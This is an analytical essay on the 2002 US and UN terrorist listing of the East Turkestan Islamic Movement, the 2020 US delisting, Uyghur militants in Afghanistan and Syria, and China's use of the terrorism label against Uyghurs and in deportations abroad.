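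The only public claim that ETIM had planned to attack Americans concerned Kyrgyzstan. On 22 May 2002 the Kyrgyz government deported two suspected members to China, saying they had planned to attack embassies, trade centres and public gathering places in Bishkek. On 28 August, two days after Armitage's press conference, the American embassy in Beijing said ETIM had been planning to attack the American embassy in Bishkek. RFE/RL (2002) reports that the Kyrgyz foreign minister, Askar Aitmatov, said there was reason to believe this but gave no details. Kan adds that Aitmatov thought it suspicious that one Uyghur had a map of embassies. The UN committee later named one of the deported men, Mamet Yasyn, and said he had watched several embassies and markets.

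No attack took place. A map of embassies is weak evidence, since a migrant looking for a visa might carry one. Evidence that Yasyn had watched the buildings would be stronger, but the committee did not say who had seen him do it. The two men had been in China for three months before the Americans made the charge public, so the charge was hard to check. Kyrgyzstan had promised Beijing, through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to help against separatists, so its government was not a neutral witness. Still, the allegation did not come only from Beijing, and the deportations came well before the listing. American officials may have taken the plot seriously in good faith.

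In December 2002 James Kelly of the State Department denied that the listing was a favour to Beijing. He said in a speech, printed in a Wilson Center volume introduced by Hathaway, that after "a thorough review" the department had relied on "independent evidence" that ETIM had links to al-Qaeda and had deliberately used violence against civilians. The same month Lorne Craner, the department's top human-rights official, condemned ETIM in a speech in Urumqi. According to the text published by the U.S. Embassy, he also said that Washington would not condone governments using counterterrorism to silence peaceful views.

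Randall Schriver, who had been Armitage's chief of staff, gave Delahunt's subcommittee a more detailed defence. He said the review had used American information as well as information from others, including third parties. China had asked Washington to list many other groups and had sent "reams" of material about one of them, but the State Department thought the material was probably unreliable and refused. Schriver also pointed out that Washington kept criticising repression in Xinjiang, pressed for Rebiya Kadeer's release, and would not send Uyghur prisoners back from Guantánamo despite a direct request from Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor. He argued that a government trying to win favour with Beijing would have done none of this.

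These refusals show that Washington did not simply accept China's word about Uyghur groups. Diplomacy may still have influenced the listing of ETIM, because governments often make one concession while refusing others. Schriver was also defending his former boss, and he was then a partner at the man's consulting firm.

### The case that it was a concession

Other observers immediately saw the listing as a favour to China. Glaser, an American specialist on relations with China, called it "a small, but significant, concession to Beijing". She reported that some Western diplomats and scholars thought Washington wanted China's support for tougher action against Iraq. Ted Galen Carpenter of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspected that the listing was a calculated attempt to repair relations. In *America Helps China Crack Down on Domestic 'Enemies'* (2002), he accepted that ETIM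 seemed to have had some contact with al-Qaeda and had sometimes used terrorist tactics, but he objected to treating the whole struggle in Xinjiang as terrorism.

The theory that Washington listed the group to win China's cooperation on Iraq has lasted longest. Sean Roberts raises it in his 2020 book and notes that American newspapers speculated about it at the time, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Taking this Islamic movement off terror list was a good thing* (2020). The Bush administration was preparing to confront Iraq in the UN Security Council, where China had a veto. Armitage discussed Iraq with Chinese leaders on the day he announced the listing. He also argued that a country should not be able to defy the council's resolutions.

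On 8 November 2002 China voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm, as did every other member of the Security Council, including France, Russia and Syria. China then opposed the invasion in March 2003. If the United States listed the group to win Chinese support on Iraq, it gained little that China would not have given anyway. American officials could still have hoped for more when they decided on the listing.

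China's new rules on missile exports fit the idea of an exchange better. Beijing had promised in November 2000 to control these exports, and Washington had complained ever since that it was not keeping the promise. Chinese diplomats had said they would not publish the rules until the United States again allowed American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets. On 25 August 2002, the day before Armitage's meetings, China published them with the satellite ban still in place. Within a week, each government had given the other something it had long wanted. Glaser describes the two steps as an exchange of "positive gestures" before Jiang's October visit to Bush's ranch at Crawford.

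Armitage said that his main purpose in Beijing was to prepare for the Crawford summit, so the announcement clearly served diplomacy. That is weak evidence about why the United States listed the group, because he had signed the order a week earlier and a diplomat would naturally announce even a justified listing where it would please his hosts.

China also issued new export rules for all the main kinds of weapons of mass destruction in the last quarter of 2002, the same quarter as the summit (Glaser 2002, *Sustaining Cooperation*). North Korea's nuclear programme and Iraq dominated the agenda that autumn, so these rules may have had nothing to do with ETIM.

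### What would settle the question

Roberts told Delahunt's subcommittee in 2009 that if the listing was not a bargain, it might have come from a serious defect in how the United States gathered intelligence on terrorist groups. The borrowed casualty figures fit this explanation well, because an official who wanted only to please Beijing could have repeated China's figures unchanged. Attributing them all to ETIM looks more like carelessness, although it also made a weak case look stronger.

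The State Department's file on ETIM would be the best evidence. It would support Kelly's account if it showed that the department began its review before China asked for one, and relied on prisoners' statements or intercepted messages that did not come from Chinese police. If the file consisted mostly of Chinese material, his phrase "independent evidence" would be misleading. Kan testified that the decision was controversial inside and outside the government, so officials who disagreed may also have left written objections.

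Records of the "several months" of talks could show whether anyone offered the listing in return for something. A note linking it to Iraq or the missile rules would largely confirm the critics' account. Finding no such note would prove less, because the two sides could have had an unwritten understanding.

Dru Gladney, an anthropologist who had studied the region for over 25 years, told the subcommittee that several other Uyghur groups had claimed responsibility for violence in the late 1990s and that he was surprised Washington had singled out ETIM. This counts against the idea that violence was the main test for listing. ETIM's alleged link to al-Qaeda may have made the difference, since the executive order was a response to 9/11. But in February 2009 an American appeals court noted that the government had not presented sufficient evidence of such a link. The court was ruling on Uyghur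 prisoners at Guantánamo, not on the listing, so it may not have seen all the evidence the State Department used.

However, the Treasury under President Obama listed ETIM's reported leader, Abdul Haq, under the same order in April 2009. It said that he had joined al-Qaeda's leadership council by 2005 and had ordered attacks on Chinese cities hosting the Olympics. Washington no longer needed votes on Iraq by then, so the listing suggests that at least some American officials really believed the group was dangerous. It is weaker evidence of what they believed in 2002, because most of what the Treasury cited happened later.

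The United States most likely listed the group partly on the evidence and partly for diplomatic reasons. American officials probably had some evidence of their own that Uyghur militants had trained in Afghanistan, and they refused China's other requests. But without China's pressure and the coming summit, it is hard to see why they would have picked out a group that most specialists had never heard of. Whatever the reasons, Beijing benefited. Human Rights Watch (2002) called the shift in the Bush administration's position China's "greatest accomplishment" in its use of the terrorism issue.

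### The removal in 2020

American officials kept calling ETIM a threat for years. In December 2014, when Washington wanted China's help against the Islamic State, Daniel Russel, then the State Department's top official for East Asia, said China faced a threat from "organizations like the East Turkestan Islamic Movement".

US–China relations were far worse by 2020. In July the Trump administration sanctioned the Production and Construction Corps and Xinjiang's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, over human-rights abuses. On 20 October Secretary of State Mike Pompeo signed an order taking ETIM off the Terrorist Exclusion List. He made no announcement, and the order appeared in the Federal Register on 5 November, two days after the presidential election.

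A State Department official explained that there had been "no credible evidence" of the group's existence for over ten years, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*. This is hard to reconcile with Russel's remark six years earlier. The department may have come to regard the Turkistan Islamic Party (TIP), generally treated as ETIM's successor, as a separate organisation, but it did not say so. It also did not say that the original listing had been a mistake.

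The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called ETIM an internationally recognised terrorist organisation and accused Washington of double standards, according to the South China Morning Post's *China accuses US of double standards as it drops ETIM*. DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020) reported that he also told the United States to "stop backpedaling" on counterterrorism cooperation. His point about recognition had some merit, since the United States had itself asked the UN to list the group.

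Uyghur organisations welcomed the decision. Omer Kanat of the Uyghur Human Rights Project in Washington called it "long overdue" and a rejection of China's claims. Nury Turkel, a Uyghur lawyer who sat on the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, said that the 2002 listing had been a strategic blunder. Roberts told Radio Free Asia that most of the damage had already been done and that he doubted the change would affect Chinese policy.

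As in 2002, the timing raises the suspicion of a political motive. The American Security Project's *China, ETIM, and the Politics of Terrorist Designation Lists* argues that Washington used the list as a political tool both times, first to win China's cooperation and then to put pressure on it. Even if it did, the reason it gave each time could still be true.

### What is still in force

Pompeo's 2020 order on ETIM, as quoted from the Federal Register (2020), revoked only the designation under immigration law. It did not mention Executive Order 13224, the basis of the asset freeze. When the State Department ended that kind of freeze on the Colombian rebel group FARC a year later, its notice in the Federal Register (2021) expressly cited the executive order. Many reports in 2020 said that the United States had taken ETIM off its "terrorist list", which suggested that no designation remained.

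Pompeo's decision therefore removed one immigration bar for ETIM's supporters but did not unfreeze any of the group's money. The freeze probably still stands in December 2026, since lifting it would take a separate decision, which the State Department and Treasury would normally publish.

The UN listing also survived the American reversal. It was still in place in April 2024 and is very likely still in force. Washington cannot remove the group alone, because the UN committee works by consensus and China has a seat on it. Beijing also has a current reason to keep the entry. Marks describes China raising the presence of ETIM fighters in Syria during a Security Council vote, a concern that other members did not seem to share.

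## The case that Uyghur militancy was a shared threat

Beijing wants ETIM to stay on the UN list because Chinese officials see China as a victim of the same terrorism that struck New York. They say that Uyghur militants bombed buses and murdered officials and clerics in Xinjiang throughout the 1990s, and that bin Laden gave some of them money and training. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2003) called ETIM "a part of the international terrorist forces" and welcomed the Security Council's decision to list it.

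Officials of other governments accepted much of this. Kan records that even Francis Taylor, who declined to call the East Turkestan movement terrorist, said that people from western China were "involved in terrorist activities in Afghanistan". A year later Lorne Craner, the State Department's human-rights chief, described ETIM as "Al Qaeda-linked". In 2026, the UN experts who monitor the sanctions were still reporting on the group's weapons and training.

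Beijing also accuses the United States of "double standards" over the Uyghurs. It complains that Western governments call train bombings in Madrid terrorism but respond to bus bombings in Urumqi by asking what China did to provoke the bombers. Relatives of the nine people killed in the 1997 Urumqi bus bombings could reasonably resent that.

Few of Beijing's critics deny that some Uyghurs have killed civilians. But Beijing's claim of a shared threat also requires that a group abroad organised at least some of the killing and was close enough to al-Qaeda to endanger Americans too.

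### The report of January 2002

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its evidence on 21 January 2002. It blamed "East Turkestan" forces in general for the 200-odd incidents and 162 deaths that the US Treasury later attributed to ETIM alone. According to Dawn's *Beijing defends crackdown* (2002), the cabinet said a group based in South Asia had "the unstinting support of Osama bin Laden". Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur Separatist Denies Links to Taliban, Al-Qaeda* (2002) quotes the cabinet's denial that it had "taken advantage of any opportunity to institute suppression".

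Most of the incidents probably happened. The Finnish researcher Naarajarvi accepts this but thinks it very likely that many were the work of individuals with no organisation behind them. The totals come to 0.8 deaths per attack, which Naarajarvi finds hard to reconcile with a terrorist organisation comparable to al-Qaeda. A bombing that kills nobody can still be terrorism, so the low figure is mainly evidence against the claim that bin Laden was paying for and training the bombers.

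Kan found that the cabinet listed bombings in Xinjiang from 1991 to 1998 but none after that. The last ones, between February and April 1998, supposedly injured 11 people, but no Chinese or foreign news organisation had reported them. Xinjiang's Party secretary, Wang Lequan, and the chairman of its government had both said there were no major violent incidents that year. The official journal that declared in April 1998 that China had no terrorist organisations mentioned bombings in 1997 but none in 1998.

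These earlier statements are weaker evidence than they look. Small bombs that injure 11 people may not count as "major", and the journal's writers may have finished their article before the bombs went off. In May 1998 a vice-chairman of the regional government acknowledged to foreign reporters that there had been an explosion near Kashgar, in which nobody was hurt. Wang's assurance was also wrong however it is interpreted, because an armed group killed nine prison guards near Ghulja that August.

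Xinjiang's leaders played down violence before 2001, and the central government had good reason to play it up afterwards, so outsiders cannot safely rely on either account. But even according to the cabinet's own list, the bombings had stopped more than three years before Beijing presented them to the world as part of bin Laden's war.

### Hasan Mahsum's camp

Hardly anyone had written about ETIM before September 2001. The earliest mention Kan found was in a Russian newspaper, which reported in July 2000 that bin Laden had called a meeting in Afghanistan the year before and promised money to ETIM and an Uzbek militant group. A Kyrgyz newspaper named ETIM in 2001 and mentioned training in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but not al-Qaeda. In August 2001, a scholar at Xinjiang's academy of social sciences discussed the "three evil forces" in detail without naming ETIM.

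The Russian story helps Beijing's case because it appeared more than a year before China had any reason to interest Washington in the group. But Russia was then fighting Muslim separatists in Chechnya and had its own reasons for linking such movements to bin Laden.

A group did exist, although its members did not call it ETIM. Its leader, Hasan Mahsum, used the name East Turkistan Islamic Party. His successors later wrote that he had built it up in Afghanistan with the Taliban's support, and that in 1999 it had dropped "East" from its name to include other Turkic peoples, becoming the Turkistan Islamic Party (TIP). One of the 22 Uyghurs held by the US at Guantánamo told his tribunal that he had seen Mahsum at the Uyghur camp in Afghanistan and that Mahsum was its leader.

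In January 2002 Mahsum told Radio Free Asia that his party had no "organizational links" with al-Qaeda or the Taliban and had received no money from bin Laden. He conceded that some individual Uyghurs had been involved with the Taliban. He had reason to deny the links whether or not they existed, since the Americans were then hunting al-Qaeda's allies across Afghanistan. On 2 October 2003 Pakistani troops killed him near the Afghan border along with militants of several other nationalities. His presence among them makes his denial harder to believe, though it does not prove that he had joined al-Qaeda.

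Beijing seems to have known little about Mahsum. In December 2003, more than two months after his death, the Ministry of Public Security published its first list of wanted terrorists and put him at the top. The list left out Abdul Haq, the military commander who had succeeded him.

The best evidence for Beijing's view came from Mahsum's deputy, Abudula Kariaji, who told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2004 that ETIM had sent men trained in small arms and explosives into China. He also described a meeting with bin Laden in 1999. He said bin Laden let some Uyghurs train in Afghanistan but would not support their campaign against China, which was not an Arab cause.

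Kariaji had little to gain from either admission, and a propagandist for either side would not invent the detail about bin Laden's indifference. His account contradicts both Mahsum's denial of any help and the Chinese cabinet's claim of "unstinting support". But it is one man's account, and nobody has publicly linked any particular attack to the men he said he sent.

In January 2008, al-Qaeda's Afghan branch published a book about 120 "martyrs", five of whom were Uyghurs from Xinjiang who had fought alongside the Taliban. One of them reportedly died fighting the Americans in 2001.

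### Abdul Haq and the arrests in Norway

In April 2009 the US Treasury made a stronger case against Abdul Haq than Washington had ever made in public against Mahsum. It cited Abdul Haq's reported seat on al-Qaeda's council in 2005 and his orders to attack the Olympic cities. In mid-2009 a Pakistani newspaper reported that he had joined al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders at a meeting about ending attacks in Pakistan and concentrating on the American-led forces in Afghanistan. If that report was accurate, Abdul Haq was helping to plan the war against American forces.

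But his seat on the council does not show how many men he brought with him, or whether al-Qaeda gave them anything to do. The Treasury's information about the seat was four years old, and the Treasury did not say that anyone had carried out the Olympic orders. Kan notes that American officials never publicly accused ETIM of attacking American interests as part of al-Qaeda's network. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, mentioned East Turkestan only occasionally in his videos and named no organisation there.

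Statements attributed to the group are hard to use as evidence because outsiders could not always tell who had made them. Kan writes that they could have come from the group, the Chinese government, or someone else trying to mislead. In July 2008, a TIP video claimed responsibility for fatal bus explosions in Shanghai and Kunming. Chinese officials denied that the group was involved, though they had an incentive to blame it.

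On 8 July 2010 police arrested three men with reported ties to TIP and al-Qaeda, two in Norway and the third in Germany. Their leader, Mikael Davud, was a Uyghur who had become a Norwegian citizen. He admitted planning a bombing but said he had acted alone and meant to attack the Chinese embassy in Oslo. In January 2012 an Oslo court found that he had plotted with al-Qaeda against *Jyllands-Posten*, the Danish newspaper that had printed cartoons of the prophet Muhammad, and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

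According to the court, Davud, a Uyghur, was working for al-Qaeda against a Western target, which would make his case the clearest example of a shared threat in the record. But the court held al-Qaeda responsible rather than TIP, and Davud's main accomplice was an Iraqi Kurd. The case shows that al-Qaeda could recruit a Uyghur in Europe, but it is much weaker evidence of a threat from a Uyghur organisation.

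### Tiananmen, Kunming and Urumqi

Beijing's claim that it faced terrorism at home became much stronger in 2013 and 2014, when attackers killed civilians in four places within seven months.

| Date | Attack | Victims killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2013 | A car drove through crowds at Tiananmen Square in Beijing and caught fire | 2 | about 40 |
| 1 March 2014 | Eight people with knives attacked passengers at the railway station in Kunming, in southwest China | 31 | more than 140 |
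| 30 April 2014 | Attackers used knives and explosives at Urumqi's southern railway station | 1 | 79 |
| 22 May 2014 | Attackers drove two vehicles through a street market in Urumqi and threw explosives | 39 | more than 90 |

The table leaves out the attackers who died. The 73 victims are almost half as many as the cabinet counted for all of 1990 to 2001. Nearly all of the 73 were civilians by any definition.

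These attacks also gave China its best grounds for accusing the United States of double standards. The American embassy in Beijing at first called the Kunming killings a "senseless act of violence", and Chinese internet users and state media asked why it had avoided the word "terrorism". The UN Security Council condemned the attack as terrorism, and soon afterwards the State Department said that it appeared to be terrorism.

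It is much less clear who ordered the attacks. Meng Jianzhu, China's top security official, blamed ETIM for the Tiananmen attack within days but gave no evidence. The driver had taken his wife and mother with him, and all three died. TIP's leader at the time, Abdullah Mansour, praised the attack as a jihadi operation without showing that he had arranged it. After the Kunming attack, the local Party secretary said the attackers had tried and failed to leave China to join a jihad abroad, and had then attacked the station. If so, they had tried to reach a foreign group, but that doesn't mean they acted on its orders.

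The attack on Urumqi's station is the exception. Chinese police said that Ismail Yusup, an ETIM member outside China, had ordered ten people eight days earlier to prepare it. TIP released a video claiming responsibility for the attack and showing somebody assembling a bomb. The police blamed the market bombing three weeks later on five men who had watched extremist videos and formed their own group.

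Edmund Fitton-Brown, who coordinated the UN's sanctions monitors until 2022, is sceptical about all such links. In Michigan Public's *The foreign fighters who helped topple Assad* (2026), he says he never saw a claim, even from China, that a particular militant in Afghanistan or Syria had been in touch with a particular attacker in China. The police statement about Yusup was a claim of this kind. Beijing probably did not press it with the UN monitors in his time, though he may have forgotten it. A government with good evidence for its one specific accusation would normally want the monitors to see it.

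### Uyghur fighters in Syria

Uyghurs began arriving in northern Syria in 2012, a year after the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began, and most of those who fought joined TIP. In 2014 the Chinese authorities said that "hundreds" had gone to Syria and Iraq to join jihadist groups (Clarke, *Uyghur Militants in Syria*, 2016). Some joined the Islamic State. ChinaFile's *More Than 100 Chinese Muslims Have Joined the Islamic State* (2016) reports that the think tank New America found Uyghurs listed in a set of more than 4,000 registration records from 2013 and 2014.

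The Uyghur force in Syria grew much larger than any ETIM had in Afghanistan. In 2020, UN estimates ranged from 1,100 to 3,500 fighters in Syria and Afghanistan together. The UN monitors' latest report puts the Syrian contingent alone at about 3,500, according to *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary from Hong Kong's Chu Hai College that pays particular attention to Chinese strategic interests. Syria in Transition's *The Uyghurs who went to war* gives 3,000 to 4,000 fighters and another 15,000 family members.

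These fighters worked closely with Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate until 2016, and later with its successor, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. In 2015 they helped take and hold Jisr al-Shughur, a town on a main road in the northwest, and settled around it. In November 2024 a Uyghur unit crawled through a disused water tunnel and came out behind government troops near Aleppo. The city fell within days, and Assad fled to Russia in December.

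The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had led Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, rewarded the Uyghurs. His government appointed several of their commanders as officers in the defence ministry, and TIP's fighters joined the new army. The Long War Journal, an American website that follows jihadist groups, reported in 2025 that the fighters were to form the army's 84th Division. TIP in Syria has formally disbanded.

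Emily Feng of the American broadcaster NPR interviewed about 60 Uyghurs from this secretive community in the summer of 2025. Most traced their decision to fight to July 2009, when police broke up a Uyghur protest in Urumqi. Uyghurs then attacked police and Han civilians, and Han mobs attacked Uyghurs. The government counted at least 192 dead, about two-thirds of them Han. *From Xinjiang to the Front Lines of Syria* (Feng 2026), a *Foreign Policy* extract from her book, tells the story of Choghtal, the fighters' deputy commander. He had never held a gun when he slipped out of China four years after the riots, planning to study medicine in Turkey.

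The men Feng met want to take Xinjiang from China by force one day. Choghtal told her that attacking now would be unrealistic but that the Communist Party would eventually collapse, "and then we will be ready". The men deny any part in attacks on Chinese civilians and say they oppose such attacks. Syria in Transition praises the interviews but complains that Feng does not explain how she got access, which matters because her subjects had just joined a government that needed them to look moderate.

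At least one attack on a Chinese target may have come from Syria. In August 2016, a suicide bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Bishkek, killing himself and injuring several staff. AP's *Anger with China drives Uighurs to Syrian war* reports that Kyrgyz security officials blamed Uyghur groups in Syria and said that the Nusra Front had paid for the bombing. The accusation came from a government close to Beijing, as it had with the supposed 2002 plot against the American embassy in Bishkek, but in 2016 an attack did take place.

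### Who commands whom

China says the fighters in Syria take orders from Abdul Haq in Afghanistan. The Long War Journal agrees and says Abdul Haq still sits on al-Qaeda's council. But Riccardo Valle, a researcher on extremist groups, told Feng that the Syrian branch is now "totally different" from the Afghan one, and Fitton-Brown said few people moved between them. Colin Smith, the current coordinator of the UN monitors, said he had no clear answer because governments had given the monitors conflicting reports.

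Smith's reply illustrates how heavily UN monitors depend on what member states tell them. China is one of those states, so a figure or a link in a UN report may have come from Beijing.

The Afghan group still exists, and the monitors think it is growing, according to Chu Hai College. They reported in 2026 that it was gathering in Badakhshan, the province that borders Xinjiang, and that its members had trained at a new al-Qaeda camp. Abdul Haq, whom Chinese and other media had reported dead after an American drone strike in 2010, had ordered the purchase of weapons. He was also urging the men in Syria to move to Afghanistan. Some had done so, but his need to urge them suggests that he does not really command them.

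One government told the monitors that the Afghan group was small and inactive and that the Taliban were restraining it. The Taliban have also taken some of its members into their police, 250 of them according to Rahmati (2026) in *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan*. Police jobs might keep the men under control, or they might give them pay, weapons and protection. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) opens with an overview of the global threat that discusses militants in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Syria and much of Africa but does not mention TIP.

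### "A video production company with a militant wing"

Sean Roberts thinks the outside world took the group far too seriously. According to Alpermann's *The Uyghurs, China's Terrorist Narrative and Counterterrorism* (2020), Roberts finds no conclusive evidence that ETIM or TIP ever organised violence inside China. He describes TIP between 2004 and 2012, before it joined the war in Syria, as akin to "a video production company with a militant wing". He bases this on a close study of its Uyghur-language videos and interviews with Uyghurs in Turkey, including men who had fought for it in Syria.

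Feng similarly judged that in the Afghan years the group was a loose network of scattered fighters and never a working organisation. Abdukerim, one of the men she met, left Xinjiang in 2011 and went to the Pakistani border region to look for training. He and about a dozen other Uyghurs moved from tribe to tribe under constant American drones, with little success. If the group had had al-Qaeda's full backing, it could presumably have found them an instructor.

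Roberts accepts that some attacks on civilians between 2012 and 2016 could count as terrorism, but he calls them a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his view, harsher policing and pressure on Uyghur religion and culture, which Beijing justified as counterterrorism, produced the violence Beijing had warned of. The fighters' own stories about 2009 fit this explanation, and so does the official account of the Kunming attack, in which the attackers were people the state had stopped from leaving. His explanation does not account for the bus bombs of 1992 and 1997, which came before the war on terrorism.

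Alpermann notes that most contributors to *Terrorism and Counterterrorism in China*, a 2018 book edited by Michael Clarke, took the threat from Uyghur militants more seriously than Roberts does. He also argues that Beijing's perception of the violence may matter more than an outside analyst's definition, because Chinese rulers have feared foreign meddling in Xinjiang since the nineteenth century. That fear helps to explain why Beijing acted as it did, but it could be sincere and still exaggerated.

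Roberts's finding holds up well for the period that mattered most to Washington. Nobody has produced good public evidence that ETIM carried out an attack in China before the US and UN listed it in 2002, and the closest is Kariaji's account of sending men home. The finding is weaker for 2014, because TIP claimed the Urumqi station bombing and the police named a man abroad as having ordered it. The phrase about a video company also stopped being accurate once TIP had thousands of men in Syria.

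Beijing is right that a Uyghur armed movement exists, that its members want to fight China, and that some of them trained or fought beside al-Qaeda. Beijing's weakest claim is that this movement was behind the violence in Xinjiang, because most of the attackers there seem to have been local people whose only link to the movement, if they had one, was watching its videos.

Washington no longer treats these militants as an enemy it shares with Beijing. In June 2025 the American envoy to Syria, Thomas Barrack, accepted Sharaa's plan to bring foreign fighters, mostly Uyghurs, into the Syrian army. Radio Free Asia had earlier found Uyghur veterans who had returned to Turkey and felt that their recruiters had tricked them with talk of a revolt in Xinjiang. Those who stayed in Syria now serve a government that Washington supports, while Beijing still wants that government to treat them as terrorists.

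## The case that Beijing used the shared threat against Uyghurs at large

There have never been more than a few thousand Uyghur fighters in Afghanistan and Syria, out of roughly ten million Uyghurs. Beijing's critics say that it applied the word "terrorist", which fitted some of these men, to more and more people who had nothing to do with them. Amnesty International (2004) said that China had "repackaged" its repression of Uyghurs as a fight against terrorism. Sean Roberts has made the same argument in a book, and Uyghur exile groups have made it for most of the years since 2001.

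The charge began as a prediction in October 2001, when Human Rights Watch warned that Beijing might use its support for the war against terrorism as a pretext to win foreign backing for its own crackdown. Little evidence for this existed yet, so later events are a fair test of the prediction.

### Old violence under a new name

Beijing began by relabelling past events as terrorism. In its January 2002 report, the Chinese cabinet blamed "terrorist organisations" for the Baren uprising of 1990 and the Ghulja unrest of 1997, according to Rodríguez-Merino's *Old Counter-Revolution, New Terrorism*. Officials had originally called Baren a counterrevolutionary rebellion.

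Renaming an event is not dishonest in itself, and for the Urumqi bus bombs of 1992 the new word was the better one.

Beijing's case is weaker on the Ghulja riot. In 1997 Wang Lequan, Xinjiang's Party secretary, distinguished the riot from terrorism. But in December 2001, as Amnesty International noted, he included staging riots and "beating, smashing and looting" among six kinds of terrorist activity.

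Chinese officials also said that ETIM had instigated the unrest. But according to Xinhua's *Profiles of 11 identified terrorists* (2003), Hasan Mahsum founded ETIM after he fled abroad in 1997. The march in Ghulja took place on 5 February that year, so Mahsum would have had at most five weeks to leave China, set up ETIM and instigate the unrest from abroad.

Rodríguez-Merino argues that officials used the word "terrorism" selectively until 2001 and for almost any violence afterwards. For example, the 2009 Urumqi riots grew out of a peaceful protest, as the Ghulja unrest had, but this time officials blamed "terrorist" forces. The Urumqi riots were much deadlier, which may partly explain the stronger word.

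### Violence by Han Chinese

If officials had simply become more willing to call attacks terrorism, they should have done so when the attackers were Han. Critics often cite a bus fire that killed more than 25 people in the southwestern city of Chengdu in June 2009, a month before the Urumqi riots. Police found that an unemployed Han man had started it and treated it as arson. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because police said he was angry with his family over money, and most definitions of terrorism require a political motive.

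A better comparison is Qian Mingqi, who bombed three government buildings in Jiangxi province in May 2011 after failing for years to get proper compensation for his demolished home. He killed himself and at least two other people, and officials treated the attack as an ordinary crime. By contrast, the cabinet's 2002 report counted the 1993 Kashgar bomb as terrorism, even though peasants with a grievance about taxes may have planted it.

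Kan found a similar difference in 1997, when officials did not call the bombings in Beijing and near Guangzhou terrorism. There are exceptions. Amnesty cites a December 2001 news agency report about three alleged terrorist groups in Xinjiang whose leaders had Chinese-sounding names. But whether officials called an attack terrorism generally seems to have depended on where it happened and who did it.

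### The wanted list of December 2003

On 15 December 2003 the Ministry of Public Security published its first list of wanted terrorists, which named eleven people and four organisations, including ETIM and the East Turkestan Liberation Organization. The Liberation Organization's leader, Mehmet Emin Hazret, had said in January that he wanted to achieve independence peacefully but saw a military wing as inevitable, so Beijing had some reason to worry about him.

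The other two were the World Uyghur Youth Congress and the East Turkestan Information Centre. Both were legal organisations in Germany that publicised abuses in Xinjiang and called for self-determination or independence. They had often said they opposed violence, according to Amnesty International's *Uighurs fleeing persecution as China wages its "war on terror"* (2004). A spokesman for the German interior ministry said the ministry did not class the Youth Congress as extremist.

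China Daily (2003) reported that Zhao Yongchen, a senior counterterrorism official at the Chinese ministry, urged all foreign governments to ban the four groups and freeze their assets. To be listed, he said, an organisation had to have a structure and engage in violence. It also had to have planned or funded terrorism, trained people for it, or worked with foreign terrorists. By this standard, the two groups in Germany belonged on the list only if the ministry could connect them with violence.

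The charges that Xinhua published the next day barely did so. Xinhua accused one Liberation Organization member of sending the people who set 15 fires in Urumqi's shops and markets on 23 May 1998. It said only that Dolkun Isa, the head of the Youth Congress, had taken part in "all sorts of terrorist activities", and gave no date, place or victim. It accused the head of the Information Centre of plotting in April 1999 to bomb Chinese embassies in Africa, a more definite charge, but did not say which embassies or how the police knew. Amnesty noted that much of the evidence seemed to come from interrogations, in a country where police often tortured suspects.

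Dilxat Raxit, a spokesman for both groups, replied that terrorism and asking for political freedom were "two different matters", according to Dawn's *'Terrorist' list issued by China flayed* (2003). Isa told the American broadcaster VOA that the Chinese government saw all Uyghurs as terrorists, which was an exaggeration in 2003.

The Youth Congress merged with another exile group in 2004 to form the World Uyghur Congress, which elected Rebiya Kadeer president in 2006. She had left China the year before, after more than five years in prison. When the Urumqi riots broke out in July 2009, Chinese officials said she and the Congress had planned them from abroad. Their best-known evidence was a phone call in which she told her brother in Urumqi that something might happen there. Kadeer said she had read about the protest online and was warning him to stay home. The call suggests she knew about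 a protest that people were discussing openly online, but it does not show that she planned any killing.

Local officials applied the word "terrorism" even more broadly. In January 2003, police in Kashgar reportedly arrested a young poet after he recited a poem at a concert hall. A Party official called it "terrorism in the spiritual form" and said the authorities wanted to educate the man, not punish him.

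Kadeer accused China of "opportunistic use" of the war on terror, according to UNPO (2012), an organisation of unrepresented peoples. Roberts partly agrees. He told the *Made in China Journal* that Beijing adopted the language of terrorism after 9/11 to deflect criticism. But he doubts that Chinese officials felt dishonest, because they saw no real difference between terrorism, extremism and separatism.

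Some evidence suggests cynicism. In April 2004, four months after the ministry published its list, the chairman of Xinjiang's government told a press conference that the region had had no explosions or assassinations in the last few years. He was promoting Xinjiang to investors and tourists. Roberts's explanation fits the Kashgar official better, since calling a poem terrorism would not have impressed foreigners.

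### Returns from abroad

Beijing also asked other countries to treat Uyghurs as terrorists. In 2002 Nepal sent Shaheer Ali back to China. He was a Uyghur activist and UN-recognised refugee who was waiting to move to a third country. A Chinese court convicted him of separatism and of leading ETIM, which the United States and the UN had just listed as a terrorist organisation, and China executed him in 2003. However, the Chinese police named a different man, Hasan Mahsum, as ETIM's leader.

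Amnesty International made this case in *International community must oppose attempt to brand peaceful political activists as "terrorists"* (2003). It did not dispute that some Uyghurs might have committed violent crimes, but argued that no country should forcibly return Uyghurs to China, even with good evidence against them, because they risked torture and execution.

Pakistan and several Central Asian states also sent people back. On 19 December 2009 Cambodia returned 20 Uyghurs who had fled after the Urumqi riots and were seeking asylum. The State Department had objected at its highest levels, and Washington later suspended a shipment of 200 surplus military trucks and trailers. Two days after the deportation, China signed aid and loan agreements with Cambodia worth about $1.2 billion. Cambodia denied any connection between the deportation and the aid.

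Uyghur Human Rights Project and Oxus Society (2021) counted the Uyghurs whom foreign governments had detained or sent to China, using publicly reported cases.

| Period | People | Countries | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2007 | 89 | 9 | 8 |
| 2008–2013 | 130 | 15 | 22 |
| 2014–March 2021 | 1,327 | 20 | about 180 |

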